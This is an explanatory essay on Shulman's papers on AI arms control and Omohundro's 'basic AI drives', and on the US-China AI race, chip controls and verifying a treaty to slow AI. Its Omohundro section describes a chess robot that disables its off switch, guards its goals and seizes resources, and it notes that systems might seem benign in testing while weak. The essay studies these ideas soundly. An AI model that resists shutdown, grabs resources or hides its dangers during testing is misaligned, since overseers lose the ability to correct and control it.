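# Carl Shulman's 2009–2010 papers on AI arms control and basic AI drives

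## The two papers and the debates they entered

Carl Shulman researches the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2009 and 2010, while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, he wrote two short papers on how advanced AI might lead to catastrophe and what might prevent it. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) considers whether governments could agree to slow the development of AI that designs its own successors, or whether rivalry between them would defeat any such agreement. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman 2010) considers when an AI indifferent to human beings would fight humanity and when it would do better to cooperate.

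The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit in California that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", and its work as research, education and conferences. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* places the arms control paper at ECAP, the European conference on computing and philosophy, in July 2009, and gives its length as about 1,800 words. The institute published the paper on AI drives, which is about 3,600 words long, in 2010.

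Both papers argue that if AI reaches a certain point, states or the machines themselves will have certain incentives. The only date either paper gives is "some time in the 21st century".

### The intelligence explosion

The idea behind both papers goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) quotes a passage from the 1960s in which Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Shulman uses the term a little more broadly, for the very fast technological progress that would follow once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems.

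Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built before 2000, but none was. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Shulman made no such forecast and only reported that a number of commentators expected it this century.

Progress could speed up sharply as people's share of the research shrinks, because the part they must do sets the pace. If people still do half of the work, machines that do the other half instantly can only double the speed, but if people do a hundredth of it, the limit is a hundredfold increase. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, warn that the early stages could therefore look reassuringly slow. They also distinguish several routes to a sudden jump. An AI might improve its own software,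 or it might design faster chips, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Researchers might also find the right program when computers are already plentiful and copy it onto millions of machines at once.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cover several sceptics of this picture. McDermott objected that nobody has a good example of an algorithm that can be improved indefinitely. Hall argued that a lone AI would gain more from specialising and trading than from rebuilding itself in isolation, though a community of trading AIs might still outpace humans. The economist Robin Hanson thought the economy might double in months, but saw this mainly as a transition like the Industrial Revolution. McDermott's objection weakens Shulman's argument least, because it depends only on AI improving enough to outpace human supervision, not on unlimited improvement. Hall's is a bigger problem for the arms control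 paper. If the gains spread through trade, no single project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, and there is much less reason to fear a race.

Shulman considers speed the important feature of an intelligence explosion because biological humans would lack the time to deliberate at length about it or supervise it.

In 2009 nobody knew how software of this kind would come about, and Shulman's abstract leaves two routes open. Programmers might write it from scratch, or they might emulate a human brain by scanning it in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Shulman's circle was already discussing the second route. In November 2008 Shulman wrote two posts about brain emulations for the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, were debating how abruptly AI would take off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013)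 thanked Shulman for guest posts in that debate when it published the exchange as a book.

Whether developers emulate a human brain or write a program from scratch matters little for arms control, since owners could copy and speed up either kind of program, but it matters a great deal for the program's motives. An emulation starts out with the wants of the person whose brain it copies, while a program written from scratch has whatever goals its designers manage to give it. Today's leading systems, large language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, fit neither description well. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* argues, contrary to the classic arguments about AI risk, that a system that models human text behaves much more like a human than the writers of the early 2000s anticipated.

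### Could regulation slow it down?

If an intelligence explosion would leave people no time to supervise it, an obvious response is to slow progress toward it. Sotala and Yampolskiy collect a range of proposals. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a federal board that would review dangerous research and forbid any project posing an undue risk to human survival. James Hughes wanted state agencies and global cooperation, modeled on those for earlier technologies. Bill Hibbard called for international rules to ensure that AI would value the long-term well-being of humans, but gave little detail on how. Grant Wilson's proposal, the most detailed, came after Shulman's paper. He proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern" and, if so, states would have to regulate or temporarily suspend it.

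The standard reply was that competition would defeat all of this. Vinge made the most sweeping version of the argument. He wrote that even if every government understood and feared the danger, progress would continue, because advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Shulman reports that proponents of the Singularity sometimes compared this to governments' failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

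The reply is strong against a ban in one country, which gives its rivals the lead. It is weaker against a ban that binds the rivals too, because it must then also assume that rivals could not trust one another to keep the agreement. The nuclear analogy is meant to support that assumption, but the nuclear record is mixed. Five countries had tested a bomb by 1964, and nine have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. One can read that as a failure to stop the spread or as a considerable success in slowing it, and the advocates of AI regulation were asking only for slowing.

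Shulman's paper examines the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons and works out where the two differ, which is why "arms control" appears in the title. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. Shulman applies the idea to a technology with mostly civilian uses.

Two years later, Shulman returned to the subject in a paper with Stuart Armstrong (Shulman and Armstrong 2011). It starts from the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that humanity might be able to produce an intelligence explosion and still choose not to. Chalmers called reasons for holding back "motivational defeaters". The paper weighs these against the pull of a race for military advantage. It concludes that states would gain more from controlling AI than they gained from controlling nuclear weapons,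 but would find it harder to coordinate, partly because inspectors would have so little to look for. The optimists about regulation were therefore right that states would have a strong motive to cooperate, and the pessimists were right that cooperation would be difficult. Neither side had shown which would matter more, and a comparison with nuclear history cannot settle that alone.

The dispute over AI arms control continues in much the same terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which came from Shulman's old institute, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) takes the opposite side. It opens with the power that AI could give a state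 and the growing sums that the United States and China invest in AI for that reason.

### Omohundro's basic AI drives

An agreement to go slowly makes sense only if haste is dangerous. One danger is that one state might dominate the others. The other is that the AI might cause a disaster nobody intended. For this second danger, Shulman and Armstrong rely on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which Shulman also examined in the 2010 paper.

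In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. The paper appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is competent across most tasks rather than one. A month later Omohundro gave a ten-minute version in Memphis, with Shulman in the audience, and credited Shulman's comments for several additions to the paper. Omohundro (2009) published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk*. It is the plainest statement of the reasoning and uses a chess-playing robot as its running example.

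In this argument, an intelligent system is one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. A capable system can change its own software or hardware. A chess-playing robot, for example, has a strong reason to adopt a better learning method, because it would improve every later game. If its designers try to block self-modification, the robot will treat the barriers as another problem to solve.

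Self-modification is also risky for the robot, because a careless change could alter its goal and all its later behaviour would then serve the wrong end. So it has reason to study itself closely before making changes and to spell out exactly what it is trying to achieve.

The next step brings in economics. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it will play, and there is an even chance that its owner switches it off tonight. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it plays 10 games in the bad case and 1,000 in the good one:

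0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 505.

If the robot gives up 100 games' worth of time to disable the switch, and is certain to succeed, it plays 900 games. A robot that maximises expected utility disables the switch. The calculation doesn't depend on fear of death or ill will towards the owner.

Omohundro argues that a machine would reason like this by appealing to a theorem from the foundations of microeconomics. An agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and burning fuel. Competition and natural selection remove such flaws only where a rival is already exploiting them, but a system that can inspect its own design could look for all of them in advance.

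The remaining drives follow from this. The robot will protect its utility function, because it would play less chess if someone altered it to like checkers as well. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version on Omohundro's website, uses this example. The robot will also protect itself, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal, and its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

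Omohundro allows a few exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals, and credits one of them to Shulman. An agent in a conflict may benefit from giving itself a new preference for costly revenge and revealing the change to its opponent, because this makes its threat believable. This exception concerns an AI that might lose, whereas the robot in the example above was certain to succeed. Shulman was already treating the AI as a party to a negotiation that must consider how its opponent will react, and the 2010 paper builds on this idea.

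Many people resisted the conclusion. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls listeners standing up red in the face to object, although a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. One common objection, which Sotala and Yampolskiy cite from Jenkins, is that a machine will act against humans only if someone programs it to value itself above them. This objection fails against Omohundro's argument because the chess robot places no value on itself and keeps itself running only to play chess.

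A better objection is that the theorem restricts the form of an agent's preferences but not their content. A robot that assigns its highest utility to obeying the off switch is just as consistent as one that wants to play forever. Omohundro allows for this by defining "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The argument therefore shows what to expect by default from a system that single-mindedly pursues a simple goal. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a given AI resembles such a system and how well its developers have counteracted the drives.

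### What is open to checking

Several of the claims in this debate don't depend on an intelligence explosion and can be checked now. Researchers can examine whether governments compete for a lead in AI and whether that competition weakens regulation. They can also examine whether inspectors could find the people and machines that AI research depends on, and whether existing systems resist shutdown or take resources they weren't given.

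Other claims apply only if AI takes over most of the research that improves it. Only then could a lead of a few months grow into military dominance, or a state that secretly broke a treaty become too strong to punish. Fighting all of humanity would also become a serious option for an AI only under this condition, at least on the route Shulman had in mind. The share of AI research that still needs people connects the two groups of claims, and developers can measure it at least roughly.

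Tests of present systems provide uneven evidence about the second group. If a model disables its off switch in an experiment, the drive Omohundro described exists in at least one real machine. If a model leaves the switch alone, its developers may have counteracted the drive, or the model may be behaving that way because it is weak. Shulman and Armstrong warned that many systems could appear benevolent during safety testing, while they are weak, and cause great harm once they are stronger.

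## Why states would race to build advanced AI, and how the race has gone

Shulman's 2009 abstract mentions competition between jurisdictions only in passing. In their 2011 abstract, Shulman and Armstrong give two reasons why states would compete so hard. First, a state that is a few months ahead might become strong enough to disarm its rivals. Second, a state that hurries keeps most of the gains if it wins, while the whole world bears the risk of an accident.

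### A lead of a few months

Shulman and Armstrong worried more about the pace of research after an intelligence explosion than about robot weapons. They thought drones had left the balance between the leading powers roughly unchanged, because a country with slightly worse drones could still fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if AI made military research forty times faster, for example, a country six months ahead would gain twenty extra years of progress at the old rate, and would keep that advantage until its rival's own intelligence explosion began. A lead of one generation of weapons rarely decides a war, but a lead of many generations might let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces safely.

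Shulman and Armstrong use the nuclear record to consider whether any state could get even a few months ahead in AI. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to follow even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and Britain took seven even though it had formally taken part in the project. The United States could have kept its monopoly after 1949 only with an enormous loss of resources and lives. Shulman and Armstrong argue that a leader in AI could keep a monopoly with much smaller losses, so states that distrust each other, or that want such power themselves, would have strong reasons to push ahead.

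The comparison has two weak points. First, a rival can steal software and run it the same day, whereas a country that already knows how to design a bomb is still slowed by the need for rare materials and huge plants. Shulman and Armstrong recognised this, and planned to weigh how fast a leading project grows against how fast its technology spreads. Second, faster research produces designs, but a country has to build hardware to shoot down missiles, and in 2011 Shulman and Armstrong said little about how it would do so quickly.

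### Shulman's view in 2024

Shulman filled that gap in June 2024 in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do everything people can do.) Human labour currently limits how fast industry can grow, because extra factories are worth little without people to work in them. If AI-controlled robots can do the work, factories can build more factories and robots, and Shulman thought the whole stock might double in well under a year. He thought it more likely than not that such a transition would clearly begin within twenty years.

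Shulman said that a technological lead of a few decades produced a casualty ratio of hundreds or a thousand to one in the 1991 Gulf War. A country with a vastly larger robotic industry could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, and thousands of tiny drones to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. A war between that country and a rival one or two years behind "might be no contest". The leader could disable the rival's forces without heavy casualties on either side, and nuclear deterrence would break down.

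A state with a lead in AI might not even need to attack its rivals, because it could take resources that no state owns. Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth falls on oceans and other places outside any state's territory, and nobody owns the asteroids. If a state's robots doubled in number twelve times in a year, it would end the year with 4,096 times as many. A rival that started a year later could match the technology and still find the resources taken, so a temporary lead in AI would give the first state a permanent lead in industry.

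In 2024 Shulman reached the same conclusion that he and Armstrong had reached in 2011, but he relied at least as much on the speed of production, whereas they had relied mainly on the speed of invention. The change answers the objection about designs, but it creates a new problem because rivals can see an industry that doubles every few months, and they still have their missiles while it grows. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested that rivals might regard such growth as almost a hostile act, and Shulman agreed that this was one of the biggest obstacles to negotiating over advanced AI.

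Shulman was also more explicit about why rival blocs might make a deal. As long as nobody knows who will win, each bloc probably fears being helpless more than it wants to dominate, so all of them could prefer a deal to racing.

Other analysts doubt that deterrence is so fragile. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, examined the main ways AI might defeat it: finding and destroying every weapon at once, disabling command networks, and improving missile defence. An attacker would need near-perfect success, since one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. But they argue that even if deterrence holds, AI could set off arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and shorten response times. A government's belief that its rival might gain a decisive advantage is enough to start a race, even if the belief is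 false.

### A risk that everyone shares

The second great difference Shulman and Armstrong see between the two races is that advanced AI might be dangerous even to develop, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when someone uses them. The nearest nuclear parallel is the worry, during the Manhattan Project, that a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and the scientists did the more formal analysis only after the tests. Leaders never had to choose between gaining a decisive weapon and avoiding a serious risk of global catastrophe, so the episode is little evidence of which they would choose.

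An AI race might force states to accept AI systems that are harder to oversee and control. More computing power lets AI systems run faster or in more copies, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to follow in detail what the systems are doing. Systems that act at such speed also need very general ways of making decisions, which are harder to predict and constrain. Each of these steps helps the state that takes it but increases the danger to everyone.

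Differences of opinion about the risk make this worse. If several governments estimate the danger and the most optimistic one moves fastest, the government in the lead will tend to be one that has underestimated it. Shulman and Armstrong add that the most cavalier government would have the same advantage.

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, cites a small piece of evidence that soldiers reason this way. David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. They generally agreed that it would not, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

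### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple mathematical model of the race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

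A team gets utility 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team gains little by cutting its precautions.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. A team could be unsure of its own capability because researchers in 2013 knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the model's Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice alone, every team chooses the same s.

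To find it, let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an expected utility of s, and losing gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more. The gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/μ. The cost arises in the races that the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. In those races its AI is now more likely to fail, by ε, so the cost is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

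se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

If μ is at least as large as ne, the teams take complete precautions and s stays at 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 1/2 and so is the probability of disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 1/5 and the probability of disaster rises to 4/5. Suppose two teams start at a safety of 0.8. Each wins half the time and has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and its expected utility rises to about 0.42, which gives the other team a reason to cut too. This race to the bottom stops at a safety of 0.5, where each team has an expected utility of 0.25, because a team that cut further to 0.4 would get only 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24.

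If hostility between teams (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, both teams in a two-team race take complete precautions, and the risk in a five-team race drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

The surprising result concerns information. These are the probabilities of disaster, again with μ = 1 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Only its own capability | 2/3 | 5/6 |
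| Every team's capability | 2/3 | 5/6 |

A team that knows it is weak can compete only by taking risks, and stronger teams, expecting this, cut their own precautions. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead, Δ, limits how cautious it can be. If the leader's safety level is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, the runner-up does better by dropping its own precautions and overtaking, so the leader settles at Δ/e, which is almost zero in a close race. A team that doesn't know whether the race is close has less reason to cut precautions, because in many of the races it might be in, a small cut wouldn't change who wins.

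Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk even more when capability matters more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, teams that know neither capability take complete precautions, so there is no risk. The risk is 1/3 if each team knows only its own capability and 5/12 if each knows both.

The model doesn't show that secrecy makes AI safe. The information in it is about who is ahead, and its teams already know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real developers don't, and evidence that a system is more dangerous than they thought could make them more careful. They can also change their precautions as they go, whereas the model's teams choose once. The practical hopes in the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016), depend on the results holding in more realistic models. The model also leaves out an effect of secrecy that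 Tomasik points out: rivals who keep their work to themselves share neither safety methods nor ways of making AI more capable, so the race may also be slower.

### Companies in the lead

Shulman and Armstrong imagined a state launching an "AI Manhattan Project". Tomasik thought that the US military would eventually confiscate the work from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead of them. By December 2026 no government had done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest American models, and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build the strongest Chinese ones.

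The comparison with the atomic bomb has nevertheless become popular in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later President Trump made the same comparison when he ordered the Genesis Mission, but that programme is meant to apply AI to scientific research, not to take over AI companies' work.

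The AI race is much closer than the nuclear one was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparing public models may understate the gap.

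A seven-month lead is short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. On the reasoning of 2011, the importance of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it. At the current pace, seven months produces perhaps one generation of models, which is not enough for one country to disarm another. If research went forty times faster, seven months would produce more than twenty years of progress at the current pace.

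### The contest over chips

The United States has tried to preserve its lead mainly by limiting China's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Most compute comes from specialised chips, and the supply of the best ones depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

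In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weakened versions that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them. The department restricted those chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. In December 2024 the department added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

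The US government has changed its chip export policy several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew them in May. It had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, and by August it was allowing them again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

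Chinese companies could also get compute by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 a US rule extended the licence requirements to chips in some of these data centres.

Smuggling weakens the controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

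China is also building its own chips, with Huawei in the lead. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories must use older methods, which limits their output. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even so, the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which guarantees customers for Huawei. The controls may slow China's AI companies now but strengthen its chip industry later, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

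### Arms race or industrial competition?

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman called the export controls and both countries' subsidies for domestic chipmaking "chip nationalism", and saw them as an early form of the fear that drives a race. There is a good case for this view, because although governments often subsidise their own industries, they seldom forbid one of their most successful companies to sell to a huge market. The United States did so to hold back a rival, and the Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) compares the situation with the Cold War, when alliances, early-warning systems, treaties and export controls grew up around nuclear weapons, whereas AI is arriving in an increasingly disordered world.

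One reason to see the race as ordinary competition is that companies fund most of the leading models because they expect to sell them. China's 2025 "AI Plus" plan is largely about using AI in factories, services and public administration. Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw them as a decisive military secret. Shulman said in 2024 that AI had not yet meaningfully changed the balance of power.

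The H200 decision seems to me the most telling evidence, and it favours the second view.

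## Whether an agreement to slow AI could be checked and enforced

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI down, inspectors would first count the chips the two countries now compete over. Shulman does not discuss inspection in his 2009 abstract. He and Armstrong make the argument about checking and punishment in their 2011 abstract.

### The argument of 2011

Shulman and Armstrong argue that states have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat to other states, because deterrence has been stable, with no nuclear weapon used in war since 1945, and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. But an AI that could start an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as someone built it.

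Countries that agreed to slow AI would also have more to give up, because each small advance brings benefits that far outweigh its immediate drawbacks. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an outright ban would require strong evidence of near-term danger. They had more hope for an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety measures and shared the benefits among all the powers.

An agreement to slow AI would be hard to check. Nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout every member state. The agreement would also be hard to enforce. Other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore them.

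Shulman and Armstrong saw one possible way to enforce a slowdown. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on. This does little to prevent the race, because somebody has to win it before enforcement can start, and the chance to become the enforcer is another reason to hurry.

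### What inspectors could count

Since 2011, computing hardware has become much easier to inspect, and AI chips are now more like enriched uranium than ordinary computers in how easily they can be traced and how few firms can make them. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train the image-recognition program that set off the present boom. Leading models now need thousands of specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million such chips in the world, of which researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million to their owners. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and only three firms make the fast memory that the chips need, so nobody can build a secret factory for the best chips today.

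Large data centres are also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data centre by how many Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2022, would match its computing power. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

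### A draft agreement, step by step

Scher and colleagues have drafted the full text of a treaty, with the United States and China as the first members of its executive council. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is deliberately low; training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about three times as many operations. Koopmanschap and Barten found other proposals with ceilings a thousand times higher.

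The scheme first requires each state to submit, within 120 days, a register of every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. States update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, so that nobody can report working chips as broken and keep using them.

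Inspectors then compare the register with other records. If a manufacturer's books show 50,000 chips sold to a company that declares 40,000, the buyer has to account for the other 10,000. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they cannot track has to stop making chips.

Before a training run that needs approval, the developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

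The next task is to find out what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a new model must exchange far more data than chips that run an existing one, so connecting them with slow cables prevents training but still lets them run existing models. Inspectors can also measure power, heat and network traffic, and repeat parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. Suppose a developer splits its work into many thousands of segments and falsifies 300 of them, and inspectors repeat one segment in a hundred, chosen at random. The chance that they miss all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

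None of this reveals chips that a state never declared. The scheme relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites to find those. Member states would offer whistleblowers asylum. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto could make the other country suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal what was at the site.

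It is also uncertain how soon the monitoring technology will be good enough. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive information without exposing it. Their estimate is more robust because it assumes that algorithms would improve quickly, that developers could spread training over many small sites, and that armies and spies would use AI for secret work. They thought detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

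Scher and colleagues would not wait for the hardware. Their inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until something less intrusive worked.

### What would escape the count

The low ceiling creates a problem of its own. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, sites of different sizes would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in these times:

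| H100-equivalents | What the site looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |
| 16 | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

A state could therefore break the rule with a container that no satellite would pick out. Electricity records would not reveal it either, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the part of any such agreement that would fail first. If a state conceals its chips, they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, since perhaps a million chips have no known owner. A higher ceiling would make cheating easier to detect, but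 it would also permit more dangerous models.

Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh.

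For this reason the draft treaty also bans research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Enforcing this ban would involve the surveillance of scientists that Shulman and Armstrong expected. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and some 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They could monitor this many people, but a few people exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

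When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses the episode to argue that a hidden advance in AI would probably leave no such trace. An inspector who finds nothing may therefore be unable to tell whether a country is keeping its promises or hiding its work well.

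### Punishment and the critics

Under the draft treaty, punishment starts with sanctions and can escalate to cyber sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. By the 2011 reasoning, punishment must come before the violator succeeds, so enforcement depends heavily on how long a violator would need. Scher and colleagues admit that this time could be short, because their treaty leaves existing chips in use. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of today's AI. Strikes are also a much less credible threat against China or the United States than against a country without nuclear weapons.

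Some American critics expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. They argue that China has used trade agreements to gain access to markets where courts enforce the rules, while using its power to block enforcement at home. This is a good reason to reject an agreement that relies on promises, but a weaker reason to reject one that puts American inspectors in Chinese data centres. However, the veto on challenge inspections would give China the kind of protection the critics describe.

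Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control, which counts and caps weapons, is a poor fit for AGI. One reason is that a limit on computation becomes looser over time unless someone lowers it. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, and that limit meant much the same ten years later, whereas a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits a more capable AI every year. The draft treaty's technical director could lower the limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

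The rules also have to separate harmless AI from dangerous AI. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* that this is difficult. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, John McGinnis proposed in 2010 that the government fund research on safe AI instead of regulating AI at all, partly because of the danger of an arms race. His approach would need no inspectors, but it would not restrain a rival.

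### When a pause would help most

Shulman discussed timing in the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, published in July 2024. He had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he agreed with a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

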